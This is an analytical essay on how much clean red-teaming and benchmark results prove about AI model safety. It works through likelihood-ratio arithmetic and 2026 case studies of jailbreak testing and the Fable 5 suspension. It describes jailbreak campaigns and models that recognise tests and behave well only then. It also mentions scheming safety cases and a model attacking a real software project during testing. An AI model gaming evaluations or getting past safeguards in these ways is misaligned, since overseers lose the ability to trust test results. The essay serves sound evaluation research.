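In a benchmark, each prompt is a trial. Kaur mostly assumes that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, because halving a failure rate is the most common claim in safety reports. If the unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts, passing all 520 gives a ratio of 0.07, which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If it would fail on 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. The table shows how many clean prompts testers need, depending on how often the unsafe model would fail.

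| What the clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would happen less than 5% of the time with an unsafe model | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

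The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts, enough for everything in the first column but only the top row of the second. When a failure is ten times rarer, testers need about ten times as many prompts, so any limit on the number of prompts creates a boundary. If testers can run at most N prompts and need a ratio of τ, a clean result can be good enough only if the unsafe model's failure rate is above

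p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

where r is the acceptable model's rate divided by the unsafe model's. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, the boundary for halving the odds is about 1 in 72,000. If the unsafe model would fail less often than that, no benchmark of that size can even halve the odds.

When failures are common, the same arithmetic can make a failure count in the model's favour. Over 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. Seeing exactly one failure therefore cuts the odds that the model has the higher rate to about 0.15 of what they were. (If the claim were that the model can never produce the harm, one confirmed failure would refute it.)

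Kaur says that the boundary would move if an adaptive search could find rare failures with less effort than the table implies. Some recent methods try to do this. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written replies that seem likely to end in a failure, and the paper reports that this is more efficient than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes splitting a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so that a one in a million event could become six steps that each have a one in ten chance. But both methods need a signal that a reply is heading towards failure. They will probably help least with a failure that nobody has thought of, because nobody will have built a signal for it.

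### What counts as one trial

The n in the formula is the number of independent trials, which is easy to overstate. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the rest. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent trials.

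The unit counted also has to match the claim. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said four of 328 prompts drew a harmful reply. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt, but not the rate per reply, which is what users would experience.

In adaptive red teaming, one trial is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks that counting each message as a trial is the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula to their own advantage.

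One red-team campaign can be as informative as thousands of benchmark prompts. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that if the unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000. But if the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, even five clean campaigns together give a ratio of only 0.13. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a clean result informative.

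Attackers also make repeated attempts after release, and their chances depend on how much progress they keep when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini models tried a four-step task. The testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each step, and all 40 attempts failed. The paper then calculated how many further attempts at single steps a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 if every failure sent the model back to the start, because it then needed four successes in a row, but only 10 if it kept its progress and could complete the steps one at a time.

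Both numbers depend on the assumption that a model does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points. The test didn't check this assumption, and it could be false if an attacker learns from failures or if a hidden cause affects every step. For example, two steps that each succeed 1% of the time have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both succeeding on the first try if they are independent, but a 1 in 100 chance if they always succeed or fail together.

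### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that ten red teams each run one campaign and find nothing. Each campaign has a 30% chance of finding a failure if the model is unsafe and a 5% chance if it is acceptable. If the campaigns are independent, ten clean results are (0.70/0.95)¹⁰, or 0.047, times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one.

Suppose the ten teams had used the same attack library and read the same papers, so their work counted as only three independent campaigns. The ratio would then be 0.40. Suppose instead that the campaigns were independent but the target was much more capable than the testers, which tends to lower attack success. If q₁ falls to 0.06, the ratio after ten clean campaigns is 0.90. The last column of the table shows how each result changes the estimate of an assessor who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model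 was unsafe.

| Situation | q₁ | q₀ | Independent campaigns | Ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams, well matched to the target | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.047 | 1.2% |
| Teams with shared methods | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Target outclasses the teams | 0.06 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.90 | 18% |

A developer could truthfully write "ten campaigns, no failures" in all three cases, but the third would need 289 independent campaigns to provide as much evidence as ten do in the first.

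### How small the ratio has to be

The ratio that an assessor needs depends on the odds before the test and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by Λ, the clean result has to satisfy

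Λ ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

A 20% chance that the model is unsafe means prior odds of 0.25. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the assessor needs a ratio of 0.04 or less to justify release. The ratio from the ten independent campaigns is slightly too high, but an eleventh clean campaign would bring it down to 0.035. If the target outclassed the testers, they would need 305 clean campaigns.

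Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about release. With the same costs and the stronger campaigns, someone who starts with a 5% chance that the model is unsafe needs six clean campaigns, while someone who starts at 50% needs 16. A regulator might also reasonably use a much larger L than the developer does, because the developer bears much of the cost of a delay while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The starting probability and L, like the pass mark, should be fixed before the test.

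### When the inputs are wrong

The accuracy of the calculation depends on q₁ and q₀, and nobody knows either well. Testers can estimate q₁ with planted faults, but a team that finds seven of ten might have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If q₀ is 0.05, the ratio for one clean campaign by that team could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.07. Kaur considers q₀ even harder to measure, because it requires models that are known to be acceptable. An assessor who knows only an upper limit on q₀ can use that limit, which makes the clean result count for less.

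Using an average for q₁ makes a clean result look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. Suppose that q₁ is equally likely to be 0.54 or 0.06, depending on whether the testers' methods suit the model. The average is 0.30, as in the first case above, but ten clean campaigns now give a ratio of 0.45 instead of 0.047. If the methods suited an unsafe model, the testers would almost certainly have found something, so if the model is unsafe, they most likely found nothing because their methods don't suit it.

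Another objection is that attackers search for the worst inputs rather than picking them at random, so a low average failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of what they will find. Kaur agrees that a clean benchmark result places no limit on failures in real use unless something connects the benchmark to that use. The benchmark prompts that Kaur analysed were over three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. But that sample represents ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

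Treating the campaign as the trial partly answers this objection, because red teamers also choose their inputs. But q₁ then applies only to those testers' methods, and better attackers may have other methods.

The choice between only two hypotheses is probably the most serious simplification when the model is more capable than its testers. A model could be unsafe in many ways, some of which the testers may have no chance of finding. Let u be the share of the "unsafe" probability that belongs to such faults. On tests, a model with one of these faults looks just like an acceptable model, so the ratio becomes

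u + (1 − u) × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The ratio can't fall below u, however many campaigns come out clean. If u is 0.2, the ten independent campaigns give a ratio of 0.24, and a thousand would still give 0.2. The assessor who needs 0.04 could never approve release based on these campaigns, and would need a different kind of test that could find some of the faults they miss.

A model that recognises every test and behaves well in each one has this kind of fault. Kaur uses information theory to argue a related point, that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that someone is testing it, all the tests together can reveal no more about its safety than that policy does.

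### Handling doubts that resist numbers

Nobody can measure u, since it describes what the testers would miss. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) try out Assurance 2.0, a method that doesn't require a number for every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby developed it for safety cases in general. The developer first builds the argument that the system is safe. Other people then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt part of the argument. Finally, the developer has to state any minor doubts that remain and decide whether the risk from them is acceptable.

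A defeater can count against a claim in different ways. Suppose a clean red-team result supports the claim that outsiders can't get past a model's safeguards. A newly published jailbreak would contradict the claim directly. A finding that the graders had missed a third of successful attacks would undermine the evidence. If the model had recognised the test, the evidence might be accurate but no longer support the claim. Until somebody resolves a defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the affected claim, and everything that rests on it, as unsupported. More clean campaigns wouldn't change that if the same doubt applied to them.

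Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate an overall level of confidence, and found that small doubts add up quickly. They used part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. The result was nearly the same whether they multiplied the seven probabilities or added up the seven doubts. With less confident made-up inputs, multiplying gave 20% and adding up the doubts gave zero. A more thorough argument can score worse than a careless one, because every extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such totals only to compare arguments or decide where to do more work. In a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

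Outside reviewers of a real safety case had a similar experience. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because it did poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined the argument over three months. Two of them assessed how strongly the test results supported the claims, and found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the tests gave only weak support to the stronger claims about stealth and awareness.

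The reviewers' objection to one of the argument's premises was more damaging. Google DeepMind had assumed that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers replied that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any stealth. More tests of stealth can't answer that objection, however badly the model does.

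### Why similar clean results can't be multiplied

A safety case may cite clean results from several teams, but their ratios can be multiplied only if the teams are independent. Suppose that two teams would each expose 60% of unsafe models and would never find a failure in an acceptable one. A clean result from one team gives a ratio of 0.4, and clean results from both give 0.16 if the teams are independent. But if they use similar methods, the second team might miss 90% of the unsafe models that the first one missed. The combined ratio is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If an assessor initially gave the model a 50% chance of being acceptable, the second clean result raises that chance from 71% to 74%, compared with 86% if the teams were independent.

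Barrett and colleagues give a general formula for what a second piece of evidence adds. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two results,

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Given a first clean result, a second adds the most evidence when it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Another clean result from a similar team adds little, because it would be likely even if the claim were false. A failed attempt to recover an ability by retraining the model could add more, because retraining might have succeeded where every prompt failed.

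Red teams that work separately still tend to miss the same faults, so their results aren't independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, an explanation that also applies to red teams.

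Showing that two testers are independent enough is also very difficult. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. They could actually fail together a thousand times more often, once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would still probably not reveal a joint failure.

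If acceptable models nearly always pass, a cautious assessor can use the strongest single ratio for the whole group of similar results. Another option is to cap the credit given for testing, however much is done. Littlewood and Strigini mention that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. An assessor could use a pessimistic guess at u to set a similar minimum for the ratio for clean results from testers of the same kind.

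## How developers' reports use clean results to justify release

Developers rarely publish all the facts a reader needs to work out how much a clean result should count. Kaur reviewed nine reports, published between 2023 and May 2025, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in the nine reports included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even that result is hard to interpret, because none of the reports explained how closely the trials depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

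Kaur proposes a form that developers would fill in for each kind of harm before using a clean result in a safety case. They would state what counts as one trial, how many trials there were, how many failed and how correlated the trials were. They would also give the elicitation rates for unsafe and acceptable models, the resulting likelihood ratio, and the strongest claim the result supports. If the harm is probably too rare for any practical benchmark to detect, they would have to admit this and name the other evidence they rely on. Kaur thinks developers already have all this information when they run a test, which seems optimistic because few of them have a set of models known to be acceptable.

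Developers also claim that new models are safer than their predecessors. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", citing offline tests and jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders. About 300 prompts without a failure can make a 1% failure rate implausible for one model, but showing that one model is safer than another takes far more. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 22.6%.

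### Three clean results from 2026

Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described Fable 5 as "made safe for general use". Three days later, the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* summarised the red teaming behind the launch. The table compares the main red-teaming result with two from November.

The figures for Mythos 5.2 come from the model's system card, which the commentator Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those for OpenAI's model come from an outside assessment by the biosecurity group SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The last row gives the words each company used to connect safeguards with release. For the November models, the sources are Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and the OpenAI system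 card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result | No universal jailbreak for cyber misuse | Did not reach Anthropic's second biology threshold | With all safeguards on, refused to help evade screening |
| Testers | US government, UK AISI, private organisations, Anthropic staff | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | SecureBio |
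| Effort | Thousands of hours in total | 16 hours for the task | October 26 to November 13 |
| Version tested | Safeguards before launch | Model with looser biology safeguards | Several, with safeguards on or off |
| Pass mark | No method that unlocks a wide range of cyber tasks | Unclear, according to Mowshowitz | Refusal |
| Partial successes | UK AISI built a jailbreak within hours | Most participants said they couldn't have finished without the model | An early version with classifiers off rarely refused |
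| Link to release | "safe for general use" | Fable 5.2's safeguards let Anthropic "make it available to all users" | "our strongest safeguards yet" |

The Fable 5 result supports the claim that attackers like these testers would have trouble finding a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards. In its statement, Anthropic gave the testers' hours only as a total. Two thousand hours could be one person working for a year or 50 people working for a week each, and the 50 people would probably run many more independent campaigns. The statement also omits how often these testers find a universal jailbreak when one exists.

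In the trial of Mythos 5.2's abilities, no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is reassuring. But participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, for work that graders estimated would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Participants also reported serious problems with the tools, which may have made the model look less capable than it is.

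Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but asks what number would have. Without such a number, a developer can watch the figure rise from 8 days to 15 and later 30, and conclude each time that the increase was modest. He also doubts that this kind of trial would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

In the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment, the versions with every safeguard on refused throughout. OpenAI also gave SecureBio a version with the biological classifiers switched off, which left only the model's own refusals as a defence. Without the classifiers, those refusals had still worked on GPT-6 Astra, but they mostly failed on the early GPT-6.2 version. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would not have found that one of the two layers of defence had become much weaker.

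After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. That is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported problem, but weaker evidence about how the model handles other biological requests, since OpenAI knew which kind of request had exposed the problem.

### Changing the test between releases

Clean results for successive models can look alike but mean different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In June, Anthropic had claimed that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Between the two claims, it drafted a severity scale that rates a jailbreak lower if it is hard for others to obtain. A universal jailbreak known only to one expert team might therefore not count as critical, so a model that would have failed the June test could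 pass the September one.

The group of testers also changed. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that UK AISI was left out of testing before release. AISI had made quick progress against Fable 5, so its absence makes a clean result for the next model less informative. Results tend to improve when a developer drops its most successful attackers, even if the model is no harder to attack.

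OpenAI's reports show why test results for one model version shouldn't be applied to the next. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as much more robust than its predecessors. By November, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI acknowledged "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its overview of GPT-6.2 and had adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models would refuse. In the same overview, it reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which weakens any clean result about the model's tendencies.

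### How Anthropic argues that misalignment is very unlikely

Jailbreak tests contribute little to claims about a model's own tendencies, so developers support those in other ways. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely":

- experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it "unlikely"
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment makes it "somewhat unlikely"
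- the training that these particular models received makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the company's alignment assessment of the models makes it "unlikely"

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments would support alone, which is reasonable if the arguments are fairly independent. For example, if each one cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, together they cut them by a factor of 81. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and to notice it, Anthropic would have relied largely on the same kinds of assessment. If models can behave well whenever they recognise a test, the first and last arguments could both be wrong for the same reason.

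This conclusion matters because, if a model did have unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other measures would prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but that review is barely independent, since the assessment is about Claude models.

Anthropic justified releasing Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), dated July 24, argues that the new model is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and has no new worrying properties. This comparison saves a lot of testing, but it makes Opus 5's rating depend on the accuracy of Fable 5's. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, attacked a real software project during AISI's tests in July. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from Fable 5.1 as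 "low", one step worse than "very low".

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a clean result that was challenged after release. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026, the date on the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic had made the classifiers cautious enough to flag some harmless requests, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

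According to CNAS, the card disclosed that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it within days to agents working over many turns. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because a method can work throughout a long task and still unlock only a few kinds of request. But someone who read only "no universal jailbreak" would probably think the testers had made much less progress.

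Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It argued that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous, and that Pliny had only coaxed the model to continue after it had refused. The company's definition of a jailbreak therefore affects how many it has to report.

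Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. This finding led the US government to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

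On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

### What each side thought the bypass proved

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. In its June statement, Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

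The administration published much less of its reasoning, and its letter to Anthropic didn't explain the security concern in detail. CNAS reports that the administration described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. If that account is right, officials may have objected to Anthropic's response as much as to the jailbreak.

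CNAS considered the severity unresolved. It argues that jailbreaks should surprise nobody and that the response to one should depend on how much harm it makes possible. It wants government experts to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it before officials decide what to do. Other outsiders objected to the suspension itself. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that researchers signed open letters asking for the models' return, and that members of Congress from both parties demanded the legal basis for the order.

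Much of the dispute came from treating several claims as one.

| Claim | Did the tests before release support it? | What Amazon's finding did to it |
|---|---|---|
| These testers found no universal jailbreak | Yes | Nothing, because the bypass was narrow |
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | No, and Anthropic said it was probably false | Contradicted it |
| A narrow bypass gives attackers little new help | Not directly | Supported it in one case |
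| Fable 5 is safe for general use | Partly | Left it in dispute |

Anthropic qualified the claim in the second row at launch, writing that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The clean result was therefore not a promise that the safeguards would always hold. But "safe for general use" is a much broader claim, and a search for universal jailbreaks can't justify it alone. For that claim to hold, narrow jailbreaks must also do little damage, and Anthropic's monitoring must catch the worst attackers quickly.

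Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were mild, but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes used the examples from the report. Trying the technique on harder code would have better tested which abilities it could expose.

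The model that returned in July was also slightly different from the one testers had attacked before release. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Most of the earlier evidence should still apply, since the change mainly causes more requests to be blocked. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

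On June 30 Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had had access to the model for only about three days by then, so the statement added little evidence to the tests done before release. FAR.AI's later clean result was more informative about low-effort, widely known methods.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a worse result than Fable 5, but less followed from it. CNAS notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. Yet GPT-5.5 was publicly available in June, when Anthropic used it for comparison.

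The US government restricted the model with the narrow jailbreak. One possible justification is that Fable 5's underlying model was much better at hacking, so bypassing its safeguards could do more damage. But that argument depends on what the bypass unlocked, and Anthropic's tests suggest that GPT-5.5 could have done the same work.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI put much more effort into the search and used over 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks automatically. Penligent, a security company, reports from the GPT-5.6 system card that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

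FAR.AI ran fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had patched what AISI found, and found no universal jailbreak. Someone who saw only that result, or only the GPU hours, would be far too confident in the safeguards.

OpenAI argued that even if someone got past one of GPT-5.6's safeguards, severe harm takes a chain of steps, and an attacker who managed one step would still be stopped at another. To test this properly, testers would have to attempt the whole chain and report how far they got, rather than only search for single jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak that works throughout a long task is the kind of finding most likely to undermine the argument.

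Alignment tests seem to have had a more direct effect on GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in those tests. This makes a pass on the same tests more informative, since a test that no model fails is no evidence of safety. However, if OpenAI used the failed tests to guide the training of its next model, a pass by that model would be weaker evidence of safety.

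### What governments require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before releasing such a model. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one that is already safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. The code leaves developers to define how much risk is acceptable, so it doesn't settle whether "no universal jailbreak" is a high enough standard.

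US testing before release depends more on cooperation. OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary. Government requests can still affect a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began the release with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help during testing. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government tests. These commitments should improve the tests, but they don't specify how long testers will get, what result would stop a release, or how much the public will learn.

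Kaur recommends that developers register their tests in advance, including the harms they will look for, the failure rates they expect to be able to detect and the rule for deciding on release. Independent bodies would keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Outside evaluators would also judge whether the test was good enough to support the claim, a separate job from running attacks. Such an evaluator could have pointed out before June 9 that the search for universal jailbreaks didn't establish how dangerous narrow ones were.

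### Rewriting the claim about Fable 5

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak". The sentence is accurate as far as the public record shows, and the statement around it includes several qualifications. But people usually repeat the sentence without them. A version that keeps the result and its limits together might read:

> Before release, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and our own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of cyber tasks. UK AISI developed a more limited jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. These results suggest that a universal jailbreak is hard to find for attackers with similar skill, access and time. They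 do not show that none exists or that limited jailbreaks are harmless, and they are not evidence about what the model would do on its own. We expect someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

The rewrite names the testers, reports the partial success beside the clean result, and limits the conclusion to similar attackers. Readers still can't judge from it how hard a universal jailbreak is to find, because they don't know how many independent campaigns the hours represent. If there were 20 and all of them failed, readers could be 95% confident that a similar campaign would succeed less than 14% of the time. If there were only five, that limit would rise to 45%.

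Anthropic could add the number of campaigns and their typical length without helping attackers. It could also report how often the same testers find a planted universal jailbreak. Even a good result would still need the last sentence of the rewrite, because a clean record can occur by chance. If each campaign had only a 5% chance of success, 20 clean campaigns in a row would be unsurprising, but 100 similar teams attacking the model after release would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.
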